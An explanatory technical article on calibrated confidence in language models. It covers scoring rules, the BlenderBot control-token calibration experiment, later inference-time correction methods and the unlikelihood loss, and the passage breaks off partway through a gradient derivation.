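# Training language models to express calibrated confidence with unlikelihood objectives

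## What it means for a language model to express calibrated confidence

A language model expresses calibrated confidence when the confidence it states, in words or as a percentage, matches how often its answers are right. If it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty should be correct. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little besides the stated confidence to judge it by.

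In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020; journal version 2022), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues asked BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI laboratory, what type of animal a garron is. It replied that a garron is a type of lizard native to the Americas. A garron is actually a small, sturdy horse. Their modified version of BlenderBot began, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." This answer is just as wrong, but the uncertainty it expresses gives the reader a reason to check it.

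A model should express doubt mostly on its wrong answers, because a hedge that comes with every answer carries no information. In the modified chatbot, a separate predictor estimated whether each answer was right, and a control then adjusted the wording to match. Could training instead build the match between confidence and accuracy into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it hedges in the right places without outside help, or must something impose the match every time someone uses the model?

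### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

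An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Length alone lowers this product, so researchers often take its nth root, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the tenth root is 0.9.

Likelihood training, the usual method, adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each next token in existing text. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. This loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if people in the training text write "obviously" before a wrong answer, the model learns to put probability on "obviously" there.

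Even text by well-calibrated people would be imperfect training data, because people hedge about what people find hard. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. A model with those strengths and weaknesses would hedge on the wrong questions if it copied how people hedge.

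A decoding rule then turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after some question the model gives 0.6 to a token that opens a hedge and 0.4 to a token that opens a flat answer. The model hedges every time under greedy decoding and in about six replies out of ten under sampling. If further training lowers the 0.6 to 0.45 and raises the 0.4 to 0.55, the model hedges somewhat less often under sampling but never under greedy decoding. The same change in the weights can therefore appear to have a slight or total effect on how confident the model sounds, depending on the decoding rule.

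### Where confidence can sit

A language model can express confidence in an answer through the probabilities of its tokens, a number it states, or its wording. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats these as three separate ways to estimate a model's uncertainty.

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it generates, but that probability applies to a string of words, whereas the reader cares about the claim. Lin and colleagues point out that a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them. A model with no doubt that someone was born in August 1961 might still spread its probability evenly over five phrasings, giving each 0.2. Adding up the paraphrases works for short answers but is impractical for complex ones. To avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues also append a true-or-false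 question to the model's answer and read off the probability of the token "True", which applies to the claim however the answer was phrased.

Readers can compare stated numbers, such as "Confidence: 61%", directly across answers. But the model generates "61%" by the same process as any other text, and the number need not equal a probability computed inside the model. It also changes with the wording of the prompt that asks for it.

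The third carrier is linguistic confidence, which is expressed only through wording, such as "Obviously, it's…" or "I'm not sure, but…". People usually signal doubt this way, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because somebody has to decide how much doubt "I believe" conveys. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common solutions: use the values that human raters give to each phrase, learn a mapping from phrases to scores on a small set of answers, or have another language model read the response and assign a score. "Expressed confidence" covers everything about confidence that a reader can see, both the number and the wording.

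A model's token probabilities, hedging words and stated confidence can disagree within a single answer. A model might give the tokens of its answer a probability of 0.97, open with "I think", and report 70% confidence when someone asks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Users and downstream programs normally receive only the text, so good token probabilities help them only if the text reflects those probabilities. The wording may instead reflect a cautious or breezy style that the model picked up in training.

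A training loss can raise or lower the token probability of the phrase "I'm not sure." Under sampling, that probability determines how often the hedge appears, not how doubtful the answer is. A model that gives the phrase a probability of 0.3 will sound doubtful in about three replies out of ten and certain in the other seven, which is different from expressing 30% doubt.

### Scoring the match

Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers given at that level are right. No finite test can check every level, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (bins), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

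ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 50% confidence. It gets 3 of the first five and 2 of the second five right, so its accuracy is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.30 and 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

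The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers without grouping them. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The total for the ten is 0.03 + 1.62 + 1.25 = 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29. Lower is better for both measures.

Now suppose the model had put 50% on all ten answers. Five of the ten are right, so ECE falls to zero, a perfect score, and the Brier score improves to 0.25. The model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it has no discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero.

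AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, 5 right and 5 wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 12/2)/25 = 0.60.

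| Stated confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The bottom row shows the confidences the model could have stated with the information it had. It ranks the answers exactly as the top row does, so AUROC is the same, but its confidences match how often the answers are correct, and its Brier score is the best of the three. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could inflate all of them without lowering its AUROC, as long as the order stayed the same.

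The Brier score reflects both properties. In a standard decomposition, it equals the variance of the outcomes (0.25 when half the answers are right), plus the average squared calibration gap, minus a term for sorting answers into groups with different accuracies. For the top row, this is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.29. A constant confidence of 50% scores better, at 0.25, because the first model's overconfidence added 0.05 to its score while its sorting subtracted only 0.01.

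Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 10%, and each half is right 50% of the time. With two bins, ECE is 0.40. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so ECE is zero. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) names this sensitivity to bin width as a drawback, and several variants of ECE are designed to reduce it. ECE is a reasonable way to summarize calibration after a model has produced its answers, but it is a poor objective to train on directly.

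A safer training target is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score qualifies, and the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the average loss is lowest when the model states p = q. With q = 0.6, the average loss is 0.33 if the model states 90% and 0.24 if it states 60%.

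Whether a penalty rewards honest probabilities depends on its exact form, not just on whether it punishes confident errors. If the absolute difference replaces the squared difference in the Brier score, the expected penalty at q = 0.6 is 0.48 for an honest 60% but only 0.40 for 100%. A model trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic score, which assigns a penalty of −log p to a right answer and −log(1 − p) to a wrong one, is proper like the Brier score but much harsher at the extremes. A wrong answer at full confidence receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

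### Accuracy, or the model's own certainty

All these scores compare confidence with the facts. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare it with the model's own certainty instead. They produce one answer by greedy decoding, sample 20 more answers to the same question, and have a judge model count how many contradict the first. If 12 of the 20 do, the model's intrinsic confidence in its answer is 0.4. They also score the decisiveness of the wording, which is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from the response alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, averaged over the claims in the response. In this example, a flat assertion would score 0.4, and a hedge that readers take to mean 40% would score 1.

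Later work calls this faithful calibration, and it can conflict with calibration to accuracy. If a chatbot answers "lizard" to the garron question in all twenty samples, it should state that answer flatly to be faithful, since its answers never vary. But if it usually gets such questions wrong, it should express doubt to be calibrated to accuracy. The opposite conflict can arise when a model's answers vary a good deal but its most probable answer is nearly always right.

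Calibration and faithfulness each have a weakness as standards. Lin and colleagues observe that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person, without having the corresponding beliefs. Faithfulness is judged against sampled answers, which can differ for reasons unrelated to ignorance. A model will give different answers to a question that has several valid ones, even if it doubts none of them, so Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions.

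A weaker notion of faithfulness requires only that a model's hedges have a stable meaning for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026) ask whether they do in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* A model might consistently use "perhaps" when its confidence is high, contrary to human usage. Someone who knew this habit could infer the model's confidence, but an ordinary reader would be misled.

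### The proposal and the evidence that bears on it

Mielke and colleagues suggested that future work could build calibration into the model itself, for example by using unlikelihood techniques to train it away from confident answers that are wrong and doubtful answers that are right. An unlikelihood loss penalises the model for giving probability to undesired text.

This proposal is about accuracy, since it defines a mismatch by correctness, not by the model's own certainty. No published experiment appears to have tried it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Systems that set expressed confidence at inference time, when the model is in use, help show whether correctness can be predicted well enough to guide the wording. Experiments with the unlikelihood loss on repetition and contradiction show how the loss behaves on other faults. What it would teach a model about confidence is partly a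 mathematical question, like the difference between the squared and absolute penalties above. Researchers have also trained expressed confidence directly, with supervised examples and reinforcement learning. Their work tests whether a model's weights can hold calibration at all, though under different losses. Measurements of released models show how much miscalibration ordinary training leaves for any such method to remove.

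## Setting expressed confidence at inference time

Mielke and colleagues made their suggestion at the end of an experiment that steered a chatbot's confidence from outside. They wanted to know whether the confidence in BlenderBot's wording matched its accuracy and, if it didn't, whether a predictor could tell the right answers from the wrong ones without looking anything up. They used a version with 2.7 billion weights, which its developers had trained on Reddit conversations and then fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to be a pleasant conversation partner. Other versions were better at facts, but this one was the realistic choice because raters had found it the most engaging. The trivia questions came from a large collection called TriviaQA, and BlenderBot had to answer them from memory.

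### Labelling the replies

A chatbot replies to a trivia question in a whole sentence, which may not contain an answer. Annotators therefore labelled each reply for both confidence and correctness. The confidence labels were admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty and answering confidently. The correctness labels were no sensible answer, a wrong answer, a right answer with something false added, and a plain right answer. Another label covered replies that ignored the question.

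For the analysis, the researchers reduced correctness to right or wrong and mostly combined the two kinds of doubt, ignorance and uncertainty. BlenderBot was set to write at least 20 tokens, so it could not stop at "I don't know" and went on to add some other claim. Annotators could reasonably label such a reply as either kind of doubt. All three annotators agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong for 94% of replies, but on the level of confidence for only 44%.

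Labelling the training data by hand was too expensive, so correctness and confidence were labelled automatically. A reply counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. A classifier built on BERT, a smaller language model, labelled confidence after training on 2,000 hand-labelled examples. It identified 97% of the replies that people called confident, and people agreed with 90% of its "confident" labels.

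BlenderBot got 4.8% of the test questions right. It answered 29% of all the questions confidently, and about 14% of those answers were right. Asked who won Britain's only medal at the 2010 Winter Olympics, it named the American swimmer Michael Phelps and added that he grew up in Birmingham, England.

### Predicting which answers are right

The calibrator is a small neural network that estimates the probability that BlenderBot's answer is correct. It takes BlenderBot's hidden states as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the question and the answer. The researchers trained the calibrator on BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the test questions was 0.018, which suggests that its estimates were well calibrated.

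However, a predictor that gave 4.8% for every answer would have an ECE of about zero. The logarithmic score is more informative. The constant prediction would have an average penalty of about 0.193, and the calibrator's was 0.165, so the calibrator's predictions carry some information about individual answers, but not much. It gave only 28 of the test answers a probability above 50%, and about half of those were right.

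A calibrator that read only the question had an even lower ECE of 0.006. Its logarithmic penalty was 0.180, an improvement over a constant guess roughly half as large as the full calibrator's. Mielke and colleagues concluded that questions alone predict correctness almost as reliably as the full set of inputs. This is true for ECE, but judging by the logarithmic penalty, the answer seems to add a fair amount. They also trained BERT to predict correctness from the text alone, without BlenderBot's internals, and its logarithmic penalty was 0.164, about the same as the full calibrator's.

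If a model is trained to express calibrated confidence itself and starts a reply with "I'm not sure, but…", it has not yet written the answer, so it has to estimate its confidence mainly from the question. The question-only result suggests that this is partly feasible, but also that much of what a calibrator learns is which kinds of question this chatbot gets wrong. For example, questions beginning with "who" or "which" were especially hard for BlenderBot. A calibrator that relies on the kind of question can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and what it learns may not carry over to unfamiliar topics.

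### Teaching the model to obey control tokens

The researchers also needed a way to change BlenderBot's wording without changing its answer. They used control tokens, special markers in the model's input that determine what sort of reply it writes. BlenderBot had no such tokens, so they fine-tuned it in two stages to use them.

In the first stage, the BERT classifier labelled BlenderBot's own replies to 25,000 trivia questions by how confident they sounded. BlenderBot was then trained to reproduce each reply, except wrong and off-topic ones, given the question and the token matching the reply's label. The model learned to associate each token with a level of expressed confidence, so that choosing a token later would set how confident a reply sounded.

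Changing the confidence token often changed the answer too. With the confident token, the model correctly answered only 57% of the questions that the original BlenderBot had got right. The second stage therefore added the original reply to the input, along with a token for "same content" or "different content". An example got the "same" token if the original model and the first-stage model were both right, and the "different" token if only one was. The researchers discarded cases where both were wrong, since two wrong answers can differ in many ways. When the chatbot is in use, the content token is always "same".

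After this stage, 88% of the right answers stayed right under the confident token. People judged 96% of the replies under that token to be confident, and about 99% of the replies under the two doubtful tokens to be not confident. Asked how many Von Trapp children there are in *The Sound of Music* (there are seven), the model gave a hedged "eight" under both doubtful tokens. Under the confident token, it answered "eight" without hedging and gave a list of the children that included Johnny Depp.

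### What the control gained and lost

The chatbot gets the confident token if the calibrator's probability is above a cut-off, and the uncertain token if it is below. The researchers tried cut-offs in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 test questions and chose 0.375, which gave the highest accuracy among confident answers. They then tested the whole system on the other 3,793 questions.

The chatbot's confident answers became nearly three times as likely to be correct, with accuracy rising from 13.7% to 38.9%, but most were still wrong. Its overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which is not a statistically significant change.

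But the controlled chatbot hardly ever sounded confident. According to the paper's confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates replies before and after control, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. Multiplying these counts by the accuracies gives about 145 confident right answers before control and 28 after. The other counts in the table below come from the same calculation, so they are also approximate. The table groups off-topic replies with the replies that were not confident. Its last column shows what would hypothetically happen if the controlled chatbot gave the same answers but hedged all of them.

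| Replies to 3,793 questions | Original | Controlled | Always hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 145 | 28 | 0 |
| Confident, wrong | 917 | 44 | 0 |
| Not confident, right | 37 | 165 | 193 |
| Not confident, wrong | 2,694 | 3,556 | 3,600 |
| Total mismatched | 954 | 209 | 193 |

Controlling expressed confidence removed more than three quarters of the mismatched responses (confident wrong answers and doubtful right ones). A chatbot that always hedged would have had slightly fewer still, because 44 of the 72 remaining confident answers were wrong. Counting mismatches therefore can't distinguish a well-calibrated chatbot from one that always hedges, which is a problem for any training loss that penalises only mismatches.

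The original BlenderBot was badly overconfident, but someone who knew how far to discount its confidence could have learned more from its wording than from the controlled version's. The original's confident answers were right 14% of the time, and its other replies just over 1% of the time. If we treat the wording as two levels of confidence, the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.77 for the original and 0.57 for the controlled version. One likely reason is that many of the original's doubtful replies never offered an answer, so they could hardly be right.

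This loss comes partly from the cut-off, which was chosen for the accuracy of confident answers, regardless of how many there were. Mielke and colleagues correctly note that a chatbot with such low accuracy has to become less confident to be calibrated. At 5% accuracy, it should express doubt about almost all its answers. But the experiment can't show how much justified confidence the same method would preserve in a model that is usually right.

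The researchers also ran the chatbot with the same token for every question, which helps separate the calibrator's contribution from that of the tokens. With the "uncertain" token, only 0.7% of replies still sounded confident, and 22% of those were right. Making confidence rare therefore accounts for some of the improvement over 13.7%, and the calibrator's choices account for the rest. With the confident token, overall accuracy rose to 7.7%, a significant gain over the original chatbot. This shows that tone and content were not fully separate in this model, even after the second stage of fine-tuning. Perhaps the confident token discouraged replies that dodged the question.

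### A switch or a fixed habit

In the method Mielke and colleagues call inference-time control, a calibrator sets how confident the chatbot should sound while it is in use. This works only because fine-tuning trained the chatbot to sound confident or doubtful in response to control tokens. The proposal to build calibration into the model would move the choice of confidence level into the weights as well.

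They saw advantages in keeping the decision outside the model, because an operator can then change the tokens to suit the conversation. A chatbot in a sensitive setting could be very open about its ignorance. In a casual chat, it could express doubt to give the other person room to answer, or commit to confident mistakes where they would be harmless or even funny.

Where nobody needs this flexibility, they suggested "baking in" the calibration, so that an ordinary model would need no calibrator or control tokens. Besides unlikelihood training, they mentioned retraining the model, as Xu and colleagues had done in 2020 to make chatbots safer. They tried neither and gave no loss function, data or results. Both methods could still use their way of labeling replies by confidence and correctness, and their working system could generate examples of better-calibrated replies.

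A model with calibration in its weights would also be simpler to run. The controlled chatbot has to write an answer, pass its hidden states to the calibrator, and then write the answer again with the chosen tokens. Later inference-time methods also add steps, which variously change the token probabilities, the finished text, the prompt, or the model's internal computation.

### Correcting the probabilities

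Temperature scaling is the simplest of these corrections. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The usual formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one positive number, the temperature τ:

p(token i) = exp(score i / τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j / τ)

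Suppose the scores for options A, B and C on a multiple-choice question are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The higher temperature lowers the model's confidence in A, but A still has the highest probability.

The usual way to choose the temperature is to minimise the average logarithmic penalty on questions with known answers. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, tried to avoid needing labelled answers for each new task. They trained a small additional model on several labelled tasks to predict a suitable temperature from the language model's internal representation of a question. For a new task, the small model averages its predictions over a set of unlabelled questions. This makes the language model only about 0.5% slower. A predictor trained with a 7-billion-parameter model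 also improved the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the pre-trained model as a reference for calibration. A language model first learns from a huge body of text (pre-training) and is then trained further to follow instructions and please users (post-training). Its token probabilities are often well calibrated after pre-training but overconfident after post-training. One could therefore choose a temperature that makes the post-trained model's probabilities resemble the pre-trained model's, without knowing any correct answers.

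This fails where the two versions give different answers. If the pre-trained model's top answer is B and the post-trained model's is C, the probability of B is little guide to how often C is right. Luo and colleagues prove that if the pre-trained model gives C less than an even share of the probability, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite, which makes all the options equally likely. They therefore fit the temperature only to questions on which the two versions agree.

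On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, this reduced the ECE of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling with labelled answers reached 9.8%. The two models can have different architectures. Using the pre-trained Gemma model to correct GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. Once the temperature is fitted, the method adds only a single division at inference time.

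None of this changes the text a reader sees. Shen and colleagues point out that dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so greedy decoding picks the same token. They see this as an advantage because accuracy can't fall. But a wrong answer stated without a hedge also stays unhedged, unless a program displays the corrected probability beside it. Sampling at the new temperature would change the text, but not usefully. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely everywhere, so a rare hedge would appear more often and a common one less often, whether or not the answer was right.

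Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* that a uniform correction moves every prediction in the same direction, so it can't lower confidence in wrong answers while raising it in answers where the model was underconfident. A temperature above 1, for example, lowers the probability of the top answer even when high confidence was justified.

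### Rewriting the answer to match a corrected number

Getting a corrected probability into the text takes another step. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, add it with a system called RALC, which rewrites each answer after the model has produced it. The best version of their system works as follows:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and another language model groups the answers by meaning. If 16 of the 20 fall into the largest group, the raw confidence is 0.8.
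2. A correction learned from labelled answers turns the raw confidence into a more realistic probability. It has only two adjustable numbers, a slope and an offset on the log-odds scale.
3. The system looks up hedging expressions that convey about that probability in a prepared list, and picks the five closest.
4. A language model rewrites the first answer from the largest group to match the tone of those expressions.

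Language models created the list. For each expression, a model wrote 20 sentences such as "the neighbour is home" with the hedge added. Three other models each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. Yeh and colleagues keep the spread of these scores as well as the average, since readers may agree about "certainly" but disagree about "I believe". The search for the closest expressions uses both the average and the spread.

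They tested five open models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions). They fitted the correction on 30% of each data set and tested it on the rest. The calibration error of the final wording, measured with a version of ECE that accounts for the spread of readings, fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the error much less. On TruthfulQA, rewriting lowered the error of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 0.392 to 0.179, while the instruction lowered it only to 0.375.

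Calibration error could fall because the text became more doubtful in the right places or because it became more doubtful everywhere. AUROC helps distinguish the two because it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With repeated sampling as the source of confidence, AUROC improved modestly, from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA.

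Yeh and colleagues also ran the system with the confidence of the original wording as its input, instead of agreement between samples. Calibration error still fell by about 40% on each data set, but AUROC barely changed, falling slightly on two of the three. In that version, the improvement came almost entirely from toning down an overconfident style. A general toning down must also have reduced confidence in right answers, though they don't report that separately.

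Some of the correction is lost when the corrected numbers are put into words. With repeated sampling, the numbers had an average calibration error of 0.06, while the rewritten answers averaged about 0.15 over the fifteen combinations of model and data set. The comparison is rough because the spread of readings also affects the measure. The evaluation probably overstates performance somewhat, because the same three models scored the expressions in the list and judged the confidence of the final answers. Their scores follow human ratings fairly closely, though, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

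Each answer requires 20 samples, a model to group them, the correction, the list and a rewriting model. The method works without access to the answering model's internals, but it multiplies the compute needed for each answer.

### Putting past mistakes in the prompt

An approach that takes less compute leaves the model's weights unchanged and tells the model about its own record. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; revised 2026) first have a model play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions, in which it states its confidence in each answer and receives a score. Each question has four options, so a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the gain is 60 and the loss is 187.

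The full record of the game then goes into the prompt before every new question. For each question in the game, it lists the model's answer and confidence, the correct answer, the score and a running verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. This method doesn't change the model's weights, but the game needs 50 questions with known answers.

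Across four models and three benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130, while accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. But the instruction to think step by step reduced ECE to 0.166 on its own, which is about 80% of the total improvement, whereas the game record alone reduced it only to 0.279.

Much of the miscalibration went away because the answers improved. On grade-school maths problems, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B originally got 13% right while expressing near certainty. With both additions to the prompt it got 82% right, so high confidence was appropriate. Improving accuracy is a valid way to reduce miscalibration, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to express less confidence when its answers were more likely to be wrong.

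This is clearer in the two models that were already most accurate, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-OSS-20B. o3-mini did not become more accurate, and its ECE fell only from 0.101 to 0.087. AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.701 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models' stated percentages moved closer to their average accuracy, but the lower AUROC means that the percentages became slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Fang and colleagues don't measure confidence in right answers separately.

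One of their tests suggests that the scoring system did little. The original game uses a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected result. They compared it with a score that rises linearly with confidence for right answers and falls by the same amount for wrong ones. This linear score is not strictly proper, although they describe it as such. Like the absolute-difference penalty, it rewards claiming as much certainty as the rules allow whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. A model trying to maximise its score should therefore have become more overconfident, but average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the two games. The models were apparently responding to the plain-language record of their errors, including the repeated verdicts, and not to the incentives in the scores. In training, the choice of scoring rule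 matters more because the loss directly determines how the weights change.

The prompt grows by 1,500 to 3,000 tokens for every question, and the longer reasoning adds more. Fang and colleagues put the total computation at three to four times that of an ordinary answer. A longer game can also worsen calibration. On a hard academic test, Llama-3.1-8B had a worse ECE after a game of 100 questions than after one of 50.

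### Changing the model's internal computation

Li and colleagues try to lower confidence only where it is unjustified. Their models solve maths problems in a fixed format that ends with a "yes" or "no" field for whether the model is confident. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B filled in "yes" for 97.5% of its answers, so the field was almost useless for flagging wrong answers.

The method, probe-conditioned head intervention, acts between the finished answer and the "yes" or "no". A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Halfway through them, a simple classifier (the probe) reads the hidden state and estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. If the estimate is below one half, nothing happens. If it is higher, the method strengthens or weakens the output of certain attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the components that carry information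 from earlier tokens to the current one. If a head's output is z, its learned scaling factor is g and the probe's estimate is s, the new output is

(1 + (g − 1) × s) × z

With g = 1 the head stays as it was. The answer itself can't change, because the model has already written it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 problems and applied it at different points in the fixed text before the confidence value. They report directly how much justified confidence was lost, which most work on calibration does not do.

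| Model and place of intervention | ECE before → after | Unjustified "yes" changed to "no" | Justified "yes" changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the value | 21.9% → 11.7% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, the five tokens before that | 21.9% → 9.2% | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before the value | 26.3% → 16.9% | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, the five tokens before that | 26.3% → 23.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% |

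The 82.2% and the 5.1% appear together in the paper's abstract, but they come from different versions of the method. Suppose that 75 of 100 confident answers are right. Acting on the last token before the value would correct the confidence on about 21 of the 25 wrong answers and make it wrong on about 8 of the 75 right ones. Acting on the five earlier tokens would correct it on about 16 and make it wrong on about 4. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary warning.

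On Qwen3-4B, intervening at the last token raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.90, so the model's confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones and was not just lower overall. Pushing the hidden state in one fixed direction for every answer changed only 0.1% of the unjustified "yes" values. The selective version works because the hidden states already contain evidence about whether the answer is right, which the model barely used when it reported its confidence. This is encouraging for training calibration into the weights, since the necessary information seems to be in the model already. Results were weaker on Gemma3-4B, where the probe was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the amount of this information varies between models.

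Running the method requires access to the model's internals, a probe made for that model, and an output format that fixes where the confidence value appears. Li and colleagues have not tested it on free-form wording, on finer scales of confidence or outside mathematics. Like the control tokens, it also depends on training. The base model stays frozen, but the method learns its scaling factors (128 for Qwen3-4B) from labelled examples. One term in the loss pushes the model towards "no" on confident wrong answers. To help preserve justified confidence, a second term penalises the model if a confident right answer loses more than 30% of its original margin for "yes".

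## How the unlikelihood loss works

Likelihood training raises the probability of the text in its examples, but it can't single out one alternative as worse than the rest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that it treats a token the model should specifically avoid the same as the thousands of tokens that are merely irrelevant. An example that begins "I'm not sure" therefore doesn't teach a model to avoid "Obviously" there more than any other alternative.

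In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) added a loss term that lowers the probability of chosen tokens. They wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves, but the formula works for any token someone can label as undesired.

### The loss for one token

At each position in a training text, the token that actually comes next is the target. The trainer also supplies a set of negative candidates, which are tokens the model should avoid at that position. The loss there is

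loss = −log p(target) − α × sum over negative candidates c of log(1 − p(c))

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss, and the rest is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by a positive number α. For a single candidate, −log(1 − p) is zero when p is 0, about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.9. It grows without limit as p approaches 1.

To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues used every earlier token in the passage as a negative candidate, except the target itself. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". Choosing candidates this way requires no labelling. The target is excluded because people repeat words too, and the two terms would otherwise sometimes push the same token in opposite directions.

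Suppose a model is about to answer a question that it usually gets wrong. For simplicity, the model has only three possible openings, each a single token. It gives "Obviously" a probability of 0.7, "I'm not sure" 0.2 and an unrelated opening 0.1. "I'm not sure" is the target and "Obviously" is the negative candidate. With α = 1, the loss is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81.

### The push on each opening

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. This changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The push on a logit is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. It gives the direction and relative size of the change in the logit that would reduce the loss fastest.

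The derivation uses two facts about how logits determine probabilities. Raising a token's logit raises its probability p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the logit of another token j lowers p at the rate p × p(j).

The likelihood term is −log p, where p is the probability of the target token, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. Multiplying this by the derivative of p with respect to each logit and changing the sign gives a push of 1 − p on the target's logit and −p(j) on the logit of every other token j.

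For the unlikelihood term with one negative candidate c, the derivative of −log(1 − p(c)) with respect to p(c) is 1/(1 − p(c)). The same steps give

push on c = −p(c)

push on any other token j = p(j) × p(c) / (1 − p(c))

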